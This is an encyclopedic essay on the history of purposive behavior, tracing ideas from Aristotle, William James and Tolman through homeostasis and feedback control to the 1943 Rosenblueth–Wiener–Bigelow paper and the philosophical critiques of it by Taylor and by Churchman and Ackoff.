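# Purposive behavior in cybernetics and early AI definitions of intelligence

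## Purpose in science before 1943, and the basic terms

Purposive behavior is behavior directed at reaching or keeping some end state, as when a rat runs a maze for food, a person reaches for a cup, or a torpedo turns to follow a ship. From the 1940s onward, researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, built and analyzed devices that appeared to behave in this way. Several founders of artificial intelligence, a field that took shape in the 1950s, also made goals central to their work. One of them, the computer scientist John McCarthy, defined intelligence by the ability to achieve goals. Similarities between the two groups' ideas do not establish how much one influenced the other.

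Both groups relied on a notion that many scientists of the time preferred to avoid.

### Final causes and vitalism

The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word "teleology" in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains things by their ends. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who distinguished four ways of explaining why a thing is as it is. For a bronze statue, the material cause is the bronze, the formal cause is the shape, the efficient cause is the work that shaped the bronze, and the final cause is the end the sculptor had in view. Ernst von Glasersfeld writes in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) that the success of Galileo's and Newton's mechanics convinced scientists that only the efficient cause had a place in their work.

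One objection to final causes is that they seem to let a future event cause a present one. An efficient cause comes before its effect, but the end of an action comes after it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whom von Glasersfeld quotes, wrote that people equate teleology with the belief that future events help to bring themselves about, which he called "a species of superstition". Bertrand Russell objected from experience. He did not see how anyone could have known in advance whether science should ask about an event's purpose or its cause, but only the question about causes had turned out to lead to scientific knowledge. His objection is weaker than the one about time, because a purposive explanation that predicted well would answer it.

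Purpose was also linked to vitalism, the belief that a force outside the material realm animates living things. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn describe the two as closely associated in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* (2001). If mechanical processes only push things from behind, and animals plainly head for things in front of them, a vitalist could conclude that animals contain something more than mechanism. The simplest defense for a mechanist was to keep the word "purpose" out of science.

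Von Glasersfeld thinks that this defense rejected too much. A person who has dropped the toothpaste behind the washbasin keeps reaching for it until they have it. Past experience and a present goal guide this behavior, not a future event. Placing the goal in the present removes the difficulty about time, but it leaves a mechanist with the harder task of stating what "having a goal now" amounts to in a physical thing.

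### James's criterion of mind

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James needed a rule for deciding which bodily actions belonged to his subject. He reached it by comparing how objects and living things respond to obstacles. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never move around its edge. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it. Air bubbles rise through water, but under an upturned jar they stay lodged beneath its bottom, although a short detour downward would free them. A frog under the same jar explores until it finds a way down and around the rim.

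The comparison works as a test of what stays the same when circumstances change. The filings follow the same path even if the outcome changes, whereas Romeo changes his path to reach the same outcome. James described the frog's case as "the fixed end, the varying means", and he took the pursuit of future ends, together with a choice of means, as the mark of mind. In his account, the agent's existing idea of the end, rather than the future end itself, helps to determine the action.

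James did not accept useful results alone as evidence of purpose. Digestion, secretion and the growth of plants all benefit the organism, but he allowed that blind mechanism might produce them all. Physiologists therefore looked for cases in which an animal still achieved a result after losing the part that normally produced it. When acid is placed on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one instead, though sometimes it only moves the stump through the air. James reports that Pflüger and Lewes inferred purpose from this behavior, reasoning that the trigger for one barrel of a shotgun does not fire the other when its own barrel is empty. He declined to say whether they were right, and cited them only to show that everyone in the dispute applied the same test.

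He also reported the German philosopher Liebmann's argument that a broken machine gives wrong results with the same necessity as a working one gives right results. Liebmann thought nobody could suppose that a clockwork notices it is running too fast and tries to correct itself, whereas a person who says "twice four are two" becomes aware of the slip. But engineers had long since built something close to the self-correcting clockwork he ruled out. Gary Cziko recounts in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of his book *The Things We Do*, that James Watt invented a governor for steam engines in 1788. Two metal balls spin around a shaft. When the engine speeds up, they swing outward and reduce the flow of steam; when it slows down, they drop and let more steam in. The governor already contradicted Liebmann when he wrote, if "noticing" means registering a departure from a standard and acting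 to reduce it, but not if it means conscious awareness.

### Tolman's purposive behaviorism

James's criterion still depended on an idea in someone's mind. Behaviorism, the school of psychology that studied only observable behavior, gave ideas little role, and most behaviorists discarded purpose along with them. Edward Chace Tolman, of the University of California, kept purpose but redefined it. In *Instinct and Purpose* (1920), he compared a human being to a slot machine that takes in stimuli instead of pennies and gives out words and movements instead of candy. He said he would study "how purpose works" rather than how it feels.

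Tolman's book *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932) defined purpose as persistence and docility, an old word for teachableness. An observer can look for these traits without asking what the animal feels, and a reviewer of the book remarked that experiments can find both even in Paramecium, a single-celled organism. Tolman applied the definition to what he called "molar" behavior, meaning whole acts such as running to the food box, as opposed to the muscle twitches and nerve impulses that make them up. He insisted that, given the knowledge of his day, nobody could infer the properties of the whole act from the underlying physics and physiology.

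When Tolman blocked a route that his rats had learned from the start box of a maze to the goal box, they found new ones. If they had learned only a fixed chain of movements, they could not have done this. Gerd Sommerhoff later made the same point with an example that von Glasersfeld repeats. A rat that has mastered a maze will swim to the food if the maze is flooded, reaching the same destination with quite different muscle movements. Sommerhoff concluded that psychologists who list an animal's "responses" are really listing its goals.

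*Edward Chace Tolman* (Ritchie, 1964), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, credits Tolman with being the first to recognize that understanding animal behavior requires studying purpose and knowledge experimentally. The blocked maze clearly resembles a laboratory version of James's wall between Romeo and Juliet, though the resemblance doesn't prove that Tolman took the idea from James. Tolman added learning, which is absent from James's criterion, but left out a mechanism. An observer can use persistence and docility to decide when to apply the word "purpose", but these criteria don't explain what inside an animal or a machine would produce such behavior.

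### Homeostasis

Physiologists had meanwhile found something very like fixed ends and varying means inside the body. In the nineteenth century, Claude Bernard in France argued that the blood and other fluids form an internal environment, and that birds and mammals can lead a "free and independent life" because their bodies keep this environment nearly constant. Walter Cannon at Harvard built on Bernard's work and in 1926 coined "homeostasis" for the stability an organism maintains through its own coordinated reactions. He chose the Greek prefix for "similar" over the one for "same" because the body tolerates some variation.

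*Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) gives Cannon's figures for how much body temperature and blood sugar can vary. Human body temperature normally moves between 36.3 and 37.3°C over a day. A fall to 24°C makes activity impossible but is not necessarily fatal, while a lasting rise to 42 or 43°C is dangerous because proteins in the nerve cells coagulate. Blood sugar normally varies between 70 and 130 milligrams per deciliter. When it rises above that range, some of the sugar seeps into loose connective tissue, and the liver and muscles store some as glycogen. When it falls below the range, the liver turns glycogen back into sugar. Serious symptoms appear only at about 45 milligrams, and above 180 the kidneys begin to excrete the excess.

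Historians disagree about how close Cannon came to the engineer's idea of control. Cooper, in *From Claude Bernard to Walter Cannon* (2008), traces the modern notion of regulation by negative feedback back through Cannon to Bernard. Bechtel and Bich object that neither man used the notion of a set point, the exact value a controller is meant to hold, and that the cyberneticists later read it into their work. The sugar example supports Bechtel and Bich about the set point. Sugar flows into the tissue when its concentration in the blood is high and flows back when it is low, and nothing in that process compares a measurement with a stored target. But Cannon also described arrangements that meet any tendency toward change with increased resistance, which is a kind of feedback. The dispute is largely about whether negative feedback requires a set point.

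Homeostasis complicated the question of purpose. A body that shivers in the cold and sweats in the heat reaches one end by different means, and no one supposes that it does so by having an idea of 37 degrees. Such regulation belongs with digestion and secretion, which James had treated as mechanical. Either his criterion was too broad, or pursuing an end did not require a mind.

### The feedback loop

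Engineers had the clearest example of a mechanism that keeps to a goal. Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) describes the ordinary room thermostat, which has a setting for the desired temperature and an apparatus that increases the heating when the room is colder than the setting and reduces it when the room is warmer. The *sensor* measures the room's temperature, and the *set point* is the temperature on the dial. The *error* is the difference between the two, and the *correction* is the change in heating that reduces the error. If the dial is set to 20 degrees and the room has cooled to 17, the error is 3 degrees. The furnace starts and warms the room until the error is gone, then stops. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the cycle begins again. The thermostat needs no information about windows or weather because it responds only to their combined effect on the temperature.

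In negative feedback, a system uses the gap between its present state and the goal to correct its next action, and the correction opposes the deviation. In positive feedback, the effect reinforces itself, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

A simple thermostat only switches the furnace on and off. Other controllers match the size of the correction to the size of the error. The physiologist Harold Hammel wrote such a rule for body temperature in 1965:

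R − R₀ = α(T − T_set)

Here R is the rate at which the body produces heat, R₀ its resting rate, T the measured temperature and T_set the set point. The constant α is negative, so the body produces more heat the further its temperature falls below the set point.

Wiener also gives the algebra of the simplest feedback loop. A machine multiplies whatever it receives by A, and a fraction λ of its output is fed back and subtracted from the input X. The machine then operates on Y = X − λAY, so Y = X/(1 + λA), and the output is AX/(1 + λA). If λ = 0.1 and A = 1,000, the output is about 9.9 times the input. If wear cuts A in half, the output is still about 9.8 times the input. The engineer Harold Black used this effect at Bell Laboratories from 1927, when he needed amplifiers for undersea telephone cables. The amplifiers' vacuum tubes would age on the ocean floor for perhaps twenty years. As Cziko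 explains, Black built in far more amplification than the cable required and gave up most of it to keep the amplification constant. But feedback can also cause instability, as when a badly designed thermostat overshoots in both directions and makes the temperature of the house oscillate violently.

The principle was already in use in Hellenistic Alexandria, where the mechanic Ktesibios kept the flow in a water clock steady with a float that opened and closed a valve, much as the float in a toilet tank does today. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes the causation as a circle in which an action has an effect, and the distance of that effect from the goal determines the next action. This matters for the old quarrel over final causes because no part of the circle lies in the future. In a thermostat, the desired temperature is present as the position of a dial and the actual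 temperature as the reading of a sensor, and the difference between them drives the furnace. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that purpose in general could be understood this way. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, considers that generalization their original contribution, since governors and thermostats had long been familiar.

Some things return to the same condition without such a loop. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, but it does no work to get there. Heylighen and Joslyn use this difference to distinguish stable systems from goal-directed ones. A stable system settles into equilibrium by itself, whereas a goal-directed system must intervene to maintain a condition that would otherwise lapse, such as the warmth of a room in winter.

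### State, goal, agent, environment, reward

A *state* is the condition of a system at a given moment, such as a room being at 17 degrees. A *goal* is a state, or a range of states, that a system works to reach or keep despite disturbances, so it divides states into those that count as success and those that do not. An *agent* is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them; it need not have a mind. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that affects it or that it can affect. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after an action, and its designers intend it to maximize the long-run total of these numbers. Unlike a goal, a reward is a score for what has just happened and need not describe an end state.

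By these definitions, a thermostat and a rat in a blocked maze both have goals, though many people will feel that this stretches the word too far in the thermostat's case. The thermostat has only one means of acting, never learns, and works to a set point that someone else chose, while the rat finds new routes and remembers them. It is not obvious which of these differences matter, if any. What must a machine contain or do before we can say it pursues a goal, and when does pursuing one well count as intelligence?

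## The 1943 account of purpose as negative feedback

A thermostat acts on the gap between a room's temperature and the setting on its dial. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argued that purposeful behavior in general, in animals as well as in machines, depends on such a gap. The seven-page paper contains no equations and reports no experiments. It grew out of a military project that produced no usable device and ended in the month the paper appeared.

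### The anti-aircraft predictor

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, on 20 September 1940 to offer his services (quoted in Galison 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). Britain was under air attack, and Wiener soon took up the problem of anti-aircraft fire. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach a plane, so gunners had to aim where the plane would be when the shell arrived.

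If a pilot could turn at will, no one could calculate where the plane would be. Wiener writes in *Cybernetics* that he thought the problem might still be soluble because a pilot's movements are constrained. A sudden turn at high speed could knock the pilot unconscious or break up the plane. The controls take time to change the plane's course, and a pilot under the strain of combat tends to fall back on his training. The plane's recent path is therefore some evidence of where it will go next.

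Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to extract that evidence with statistics. Their method estimated a future position as a weighted sum of the plane's recent positions. They chose the weights that minimized the mean square error, the average of the squared distance between predicted and actual positions. Wiener knew this was a poor measure of gunnery, because a shell that misses by a hundred yards is about as useless as one that misses by a mile. He could find no more realistic measure that he could handle mathematically.

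Wiener's final report on the project, *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942), describes a conflict between accuracy and stability. An early design predicted straight flight well but overshot enormously when the plane changed from one straight course to another. Designs that overshot less were less accurate.

Bigelow built an apparatus to simulate a pilot's flying in the laboratory. Clockwork moved a guide light across a wall, and an operator tried to keep a second light on it. The operator's control was deliberately made to feel wrong, and it set the second light's speed rather than its position. Nobody could follow the guide light accurately, so the second light wandered somewhat as a plane does. Bigelow adjusted a circuit using data from earlier runs, and it predicted the second light's motion well enough to encourage him and Wiener.

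Real planes were harder to predict. The Army's Anti-Aircraft Board supplied two recorded flights, and Wiener compared his statistical method with a much simpler one, which extended a straight line from the plane's position ten seconds earlier through its present position. He counted any prediction within 40 yards as a hit. On course 303 the statistical method scored 43 hits and the simple method 41, but on course 304 the statistical method scored 48 and the simple method 53. A revised version, which Wiener described in a letter of 15 January 1943, did no better. It scored 23 hits to the simple method's 22 on the first course, and 49 to 55 on the second. He concluded that his method offered no practical improvement, mainly because a plane has a good chance of changing its flight pattern in 20 seconds. Two flights are weak evidence for any conclusion, and Wiener thought that anyone who wanted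 to build the device should first study tens or even hundreds.

In Najafi and Galison (2003), an interview also titled *The Ontology of the Enemy*, the historian Peter Galison adds that Wiener's predictor did work a couple of seconds ahead, and that the officials who saw it found its predictions uncanny. He also points out that the predictor made no distinction between swerves caused by the pilot, a fault in the plane or a gust of wind. Wiener treated the enemy pilot and plane as one box with inputs and outputs, and then treated the Allied gunner the same way.

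The predictor only calculated a future position from past ones, so it did not itself steer toward a goal. Feedback entered the project because Wiener and Bigelow needed a mathematical description of how the people aiming the guns moved, and they came to think that voluntary movement works by feedback. A person picking up a pencil decides to pick it up without deciding which muscles to contract. During the movement, the nervous system continuously receives information from the eyes, or from the joints and muscles, about how far the action still is from completion.

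If this was right, then excessive feedback should disrupt a person's movements just as it disrupts a machine's. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, a collaborator of Walter Cannon at Harvard, whether any illness makes patients overshoot and swing out of control when they attempt an action. He immediately named purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Wiener regarded this as a most significant confirmation. The match is some evidence for their idea, since they predicted the symptom before they heard of it, but one matching symptom does not rule out other causes of tremor.

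### Behavior as input and output

Rosenblueth and colleagues call their method "behavioristic", meaning that it considers only an object's output and how that output relates to its input. The output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and the input is any outside event that changes the object. The method leaves out what the object is made of and how its parts fit together, which are the main concern of what they call functional analysis. "Behavior" in this sense covers any change in an object's relation to its surroundings that an observer can detect from outside.

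The method suits a gunner, who cannot examine the pilot and sees only the plane's track. It also allows a single vocabulary for machines and organisms, which look very different under functional analysis. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" notes that organisms are made largely of protein and machines largely of metal. A nerve fiber conducts about a thousand impulses a second at best, whereas electrical machines readily work at a million cycles a second. A television receiver builds its picture from one point that scans the image very fast, but a human eye uses about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods at the same time. These differences do not affect how behavior is classified, because a television and an eye can differ in every part and still respond to light in similar ways.

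Although the 1943 paper calls its approach behavioristic, it does not simply adopt the doctrine of the behaviorist psychologists. Najafi and Galison describe Wiener as wanting to extend behaviorism to deal with intention, which its critics said it could not explain. Tolman had already tried to make purpose observable, but his criteria were persistence and the ability to learn rather than negative feedback. The 1943 paper cites nobody, so its similarity to Tolman's work is no evidence that its authors drew on him.

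### The classification

The authors sort behavior by a series of two-way divisions, each of which splits one of the classes before it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behavior by the source of its energy. In active behavior, the object supplies the energy for what it does. In passive behavior, the energy comes from elsewhere, as when someone throws a stone. The soaring flight of a bird is also passive, because the bird only controls energy that remains outside it. Oddly, this means a bird that soars toward its nest would not be acting purposefully, since the paper recognizes purpose only within active behavior.

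"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behavior into purposeful and random. Behavior is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. When a person lifts a glass of water to drink, for example, the person selects the purpose, and the muscles follow without separate commands. The paper suggests that physiologists had made so little progress in explaining voluntary action because stimulating the motor area of the brain sets off an output pathway without setting off a purpose.

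"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives three examples of machines that are not purposeful, in reply to some contemporaries who held that all machines are. A roulette wheel is designed specifically to be purposeless. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move toward a final condition. Someone may use a gun to hit a target, but reaching a target is not part of how the gun works, and the same gun can be fired at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, on the other hand, has its purpose built in. According to the paper, engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for machines of this kind.

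"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" next divides purposeful behavior by whether it involves feedback. The paper notes that engineers used "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a machine's output energy returns as input. The paper says the returning signal then adds to the original one, as in an amplifier, but this is too general, since Harold Black's telephone amplifiers subtracted the returning signal. The paper adopts the narrow sense, in which an object's remaining distance from a goal controls its behavior, and signals from the goal restrict output that would carry the object too far.

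"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses a snake striking at a frog as its main example of purposeful behavior without feedback. The snake aims and then strikes without further guidance, because the strike is so fast that a nerve impulse from the eye would probably not have time to travel through the brain to the muscles and alter the movement. A torpedo that follows a ship keeps receiving signals, so it can adjust to a moving target.

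Behavior with feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, without predicting where the source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be, not to where it is. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls this first-order prediction, because the cat must foresee one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires a still higher order.

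The senses and internal organization of an animal or machine both limit what it can predict. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell gives it information only about distance, not about change over time. To anticipate a moving light, a machine needs both a photoelectric cell and a structure that can interpret its signals. The paper says that the nervous system of a rat or dog probably cannot manage predictions of the third or fourth order, and suggests that this limit may be part of the difference between humans and other mammals. It offers no measurements to support this and no rule for counting orders beyond its few examples.

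"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" acknowledges that its divisions of behavior are arbitrary and rest on criteria of different kinds. Behavior could just as well be sorted by whether output is proportional to input. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow prefer their own scheme because it emphasizes prediction and purpose and applies to both machines and organisms.

### When the correction is too large

Negative feedback does not guarantee that a system reaches its goal. Suppose that a machine measures its error at regular steps and each time makes a correction equal to the error multiplied by a number k. The new error is then the old error multiplied by 1 − k:

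eₙ₊₁ = (1 − k)eₙ

If the machine starts 10 units from its goal, what happens next depends on the size of k. A negative error means the machine has gone past the goal.

| k | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 2.5 | 10 | −15 | 22.5 | −33.75 |

With k = 0.5, the machine corrects half the error each time and approaches the goal from one side. With k = 1.5, it overshoots at every step, but each overshoot is smaller than the last, so it still converges on the goal. At k = 2, the error swings between 10 and −10 forever, and above that value, as with k = 2.5, every correction leaves the machine further away than before. In every case the correction opposes the error, and the machine with k = 2.5 fails only because it corrects too much.

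Rosenblueth and colleagues describe how negative feedback can fail in a machine that steers toward a moving light. When the light moves, the machine turns too far, and the light then stimulates it even more strongly in the opposite direction. The machine swings back further still, and the growing oscillations make it miss the light.

They compare this with a patient whose cerebellum is diseased. Nothing is obviously wrong while the patient rests. When the patient tries to bring a glass of water from the table to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. The row for k = 2.5 shows the same growing swings to either side of the goal. The model also fits the patient's steadiness at rest, because an error of zero stays at zero for any k. From this comparison, they suggest that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved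 in purposeful movement.

Delay can produce the same result with a smaller correction. With k = 1.5, the error settles in the table. But if each correction responds to the error one step earlier, an error that has been 10 for two steps goes on to −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5 and 36.25. A delayed correction may push the machine further in the direction in which it has already gone too far. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow mean this when they write that poorly damped feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies. A tremor alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a patient's corrections are too strong or too late.

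Too little feedback is just as disabling. Wiener describes patients with tabes dorsalis, a late form of syphilis that damages the part of the spinal cord carrying sensation from the limbs. Their muscles are healthy, but they kick each leg forward and watch their feet as they walk. They fall if blindfolded. Without sensation from their joints and muscles, they depend on their eyes and inner ears to know where their bodies are.

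### Purpose without feedback, and a vague definition

Rosenblueth and colleagues write that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", but in the same paragraph they describe purposeful behavior without it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" partly reconciles its claim that purpose requires feedback with its example of a snake striking at a frog without feedback. It says that an object needs signals from its goal "at some time" to reach it, whereas behavior without feedback lacks signals only while it is under way. The snake gets its signal by seeing the frog before it strikes. But a single look in advance is not feedback in the sense the paper has just adopted, in which the remaining error controls the action. Another example, a machine that someone has set to run into a lamp although it cannot detect light, is harder to reconcile with the claim. This machine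 never receives a signal from the lamp, and it resembles the gun, to which the paper denies any purpose of its own. The paper must either exclude the machine from the purposeful class or give up the claim that purpose requires feedback.

The other difficulty is the definition of purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls this definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but insists that the concept of purpose is useful and should be kept. Its defense is that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not an arbitrary interpretation. That may be true, but it appeals to a person's awareness of choosing and to what happens in the brain, both of which the behavioristic method leaves out. The defense also does not apply to the torpedo, which has no voluntary acts. The philosopher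 Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition excludes almost nothing.

The narrower idea of behavior under feedback is less vague, because an observer can test for it from outside. If a ship changes course after the launch, a target-seeking torpedo turns and a shell does not. The experimenter changes the input and watches the output, as the behavioristic method requires. Some vagueness remains because "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines the error as the distance from the final state "interpreted as the purpose". The test can show that a torpedo follows a ship, but someone still has to decide that the ship is its goal.

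### Teleology without a future cause

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the term "teleological" for purposeful behavior controlled by feedback. By the paper's definitions, a snake's strike is purposeful but not teleological, while a torpedo's pursuit of its target is both.

In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology," Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow blame the poor reputation of teleology on the belief that it requires a cause later than its effect. They argue that scientists were right to reject such causes but wrong to reject purpose along with them. Defining purpose as negative feedback requires no later cause, because a target-seeking torpedo, like a thermostat, responds only to its present error. This explains the torpedo's turns even if it misses, when there is no later collision that could have caused them.

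Teleology, on this account, is the opposite of behavior without feedback. People had previously contrasted it with determinism, as if a thing that pursued an end must escape ordinary physical law, but here both kinds of behavior are deterministic wherever determinism applies. Rosenblueth and colleagues leave the general question of causality aside and say that purpose, as they define it, is independent of causality. Von Glasersfeld later addressed part of this question in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, where he divides the old notion of a final cause in two and connects the half that he finds scientifically acceptable with the negative feedback loop.

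"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purpose and never uses the word "intelligence". Under its definition, a torpedo and a person reaching for a glass both show behavior controlled by feedback, and neither counts as more intelligent than the other. The orders of prediction come closest to a scale of ability, but the paper presents them as a way to sort increasingly complex behavior. The classification also leaves out learning, which comes up only in a passage about a hypothetical robot built by an engineer with the technology of the day. The paper says the robot's learning and memory would be quite rudimentary.

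### Wiener's wider claim

Rosenblueth presented the ideas in 1942 at a New York meeting on inhibition in the nervous system. Warren McCulloch of the University of Illinois medical school, who was interested in the organization of the brain, was in the audience. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, McCulloch explained that the problem concerned signals in closed paths, where information goes around the circuit and energy is immaterial. This was a shift in emphasis from the 1943 classification, which begins with the source of an object's energy.

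Sugimoto's *ウィーナーの「サイバネティクス」構想の変遷*, a history of Wiener's plans for what became cybernetics between 1942 and 1945, traces two changes in what he took to be its central concept. It was negative feedback in 1943 and became control in 1944, while he was working with the computer pioneer John von Neumann. By 1945 it was communication, which he hoped would connect the engineering of control systems with that of computers. He and his colleagues chose the name "cybernetics" in 1947, from the Greek word for a steersman.

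*Cybernetics* (1948) extends the account from reaching an end to keeping a condition steady. In the 1943 paper, the goal is a final condition, and most of the examples are pursuits, strikes and throws. A thermostat never reaches a final condition, so it is unclear whether it would have passed the test that the clock failed. In the book, Wiener treats the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as standard cases of feedback, and he describes the body's homeostasis as an assembly of thermostats, governors and automatic chemical controls. He is plainly drawing on Cannon, whose *The Wisdom of the Body* he cites. Bechtel and Bich object to this kind of reading.

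The book also explains why one loop is often not enough. A ship's gyrocompass measures how far the ship has strayed from its course. If this deviation controls how fast the rudder turns, no amount of feedback will make the steering stable. The rudder keeps turning as long as any deviation remains, so it reaches its greatest angle just as the ship comes back on course, and the ship overshoots. The remedy is to make the rudder's angle, rather than its speed, proportional to the deviation. A second feedback loop does this by comparing the rudder's angle with the deviation and moving the rudder until the two correspond.

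Wiener thought that the voluntary feedback that guides a hand to a glass relies on other feedbacks that maintain posture and muscle tone. This helped him distinguish two kinds of tremor. A patient with cerebellar damage shakes only when attempting a task. The tremor of Parkinson's disease is most typical at rest and often eases during a task, so some surgeons who have it still operate well. Wiener attributed the first tremor to the voluntary loop and the second to a postural one. The distinction matches the symptoms, but a theory that can add another loop for each new tremor is hard to refute until physiologists locate the loops independently. Wiener considered locating them one of the great tasks ahead.

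He added two forms of feedback that go beyond simple pursuit. In anticipatory feedback, the error is the distance from a predicted position. A duck hunter corrects the gun toward where the duck is going to be, as an anti-aircraft gunner must also do with a plane. In informative feedback, a system tests how it responds before it relies on that response. A driver on an icy road gives the steering wheel a series of small, quick turns, too slight to cause a serious skid but enough to feel how slippery the surface is. The driver learns from these turns how the car will react to steering, rather than how far it is from a goal, and changes the method of control accordingly.

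Wiener's ambitions went well beyond steering. Najafi and Galison recount that in November 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring asked him whether other mental functions could be described from the outside and modeled in circuits. Wiener told him to send a list. Boring's list had 14 items, and "generalization" and "abstraction" were added later.

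## Whether feedback is enough for purpose

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argued that the 1943 definition of purpose covered things that have no purpose and left out things that have one. The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* carried his criticism, a reply by two of the 1943 authors, and his rejoinder, one after another.

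### Things without a purpose

Taylor objected even to the 1943 paper's definition of behavior. If any change in an object's relation to its surroundings counts as behavior, a still object behaves whenever the things around it move. This objection barely weakens the paper's account of purpose, because the paper limits purpose to objects that supply their own energy, and a still object supplies none.

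The definition of purpose is easier to attack, because it requires a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else, and almost any process that stops meets that requirement. When a clock runs down, for example, its hands stop at a definite angle. If an observer may call whatever state results the goal, then everything has a goal and always reaches it. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

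In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener answered Taylor's objections to their earlier paper. They argued that if science is to use the word "purpose" at all, observers must be able to recognize purpose from the act, whatever the acting thing is made of. They imagined a car that follows a man down a road to run him over. They would analyze the car's behavior the same way whether it was controlled by a person or by mechanical sense organs and controls.

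That is a fair reason to treat the two cars alike, but it does not explain how to identify the goal. The test that distinguishes a target-seeking torpedo from a shell can identify it. If the man crosses the road, the car swerves after him, whereas a clock that is wound less does nothing to compensate. Taylor's objection therefore defeats the vague definition but not the narrower idea of control by feedback.

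Taylor restated that narrower idea of negative feedback without mentioning a goal. An object is under negative feedback, he wrote, when the effects of its behavior act back on it and oppose whatever it is doing. Anyone can accept this description and still refuse to call the result purpose. In his rejoinder, Taylor cited the psychologist Stevenson Smith, who in 1914 had described many cases of such self-adjustment without ever connecting them with purpose.

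The rejoinder also cited a 1917 article by the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry. It reviewed a thesis that Taylor considered virtually identical to the cybernetic one, and its examples included the thermostat and the steam-engine governor. Nahas (2025) argues in *Organisms as Agents* that cybernetics drew on behavioristic accounts of purpose by philosophers whom Wiener knew and learned from. Perry's article shows that the idea was in print a generation before 1943, but not that Wiener took it from that article.

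### Choice among means

C. West Churchman and Russell Ackoff, two philosophers who later helped to found operations research, also thought that the 1943 account counted too many things as purposive. Their *Purposive Behavior and Cybernetics* appeared in the same month as the Taylor exchange. They kept the behavioral method but required choice, reserving the word "purposive" for things that can pursue an end by different means in the same situation. A target-seeking torpedo does not qualify, because when a ship's noise comes from the left, it can only turn left.

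Ackoff later gave this idea a formal definition. Let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities that an individual takes the first or the second of two courses of action in a given environment. Let V be the value of some outcome to that individual, and let E₁ and E₂ measure how efficiently each course produces the outcome. The individual is in a "purposeful state" if

P₁ > 0 and P₂ > 0, V > 0, E₁ > 0 and E₂ > 0, and E₁ ≠ E₂.

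In words, the individual wants something and can pursue it in at least two ways, one of which works better. Suppose a rat at a fork takes the left path on 80 percent of its runs and the right path on the rest. If the left path leads it to food nine times in ten and the right path six times in ten, the rat meets the definition. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 does not, because the probability that it starts the furnace is 1.

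Under this definition, a rat that has learned which path is better and always takes it no longer counts as purposeful, because its P₂ = 0. Ackoff could avoid this by describing the environment more broadly, as "a maze" instead of "this fork with food on the left". But if the thermostat's environment is "a house in winter", the thermostat also sometimes starts the furnace and sometimes stops it. Whether the definition separates the rat from the thermostat then depends on how finely someone describes the situation.

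Feedback can still explain how a torpedo reaches a ship, but Churchman and Ackoff wanted to reserve the word "purposive" for something that a single loop with a single response lacks. Tolman's experiments with rats showed that this difference is real.

### Missing objects and surplus goals

People sometimes search a drawer for matches when none are left, and expeditions have set out for cities that never existed. Such searches are clearly purposive, but the 1943 definition excludes them because nobody can reach a definite relation to something that does not exist. A nonexistent object also cannot send the "signals from the goal" that Rosenblueth and colleagues thought necessary to direct behavior.

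Taylor's opponents had rebuked him for not giving his own account of purpose. In his rejoinder he defined purposive behavior by an agent's desire for something in the future and its belief that the behavior will help bring that thing about. This definition covers a person who searches a drawer for matches when there are none, because the person can still want matches and believe that searching will produce them. Taylor did not require the agent to be conscious of the belief. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

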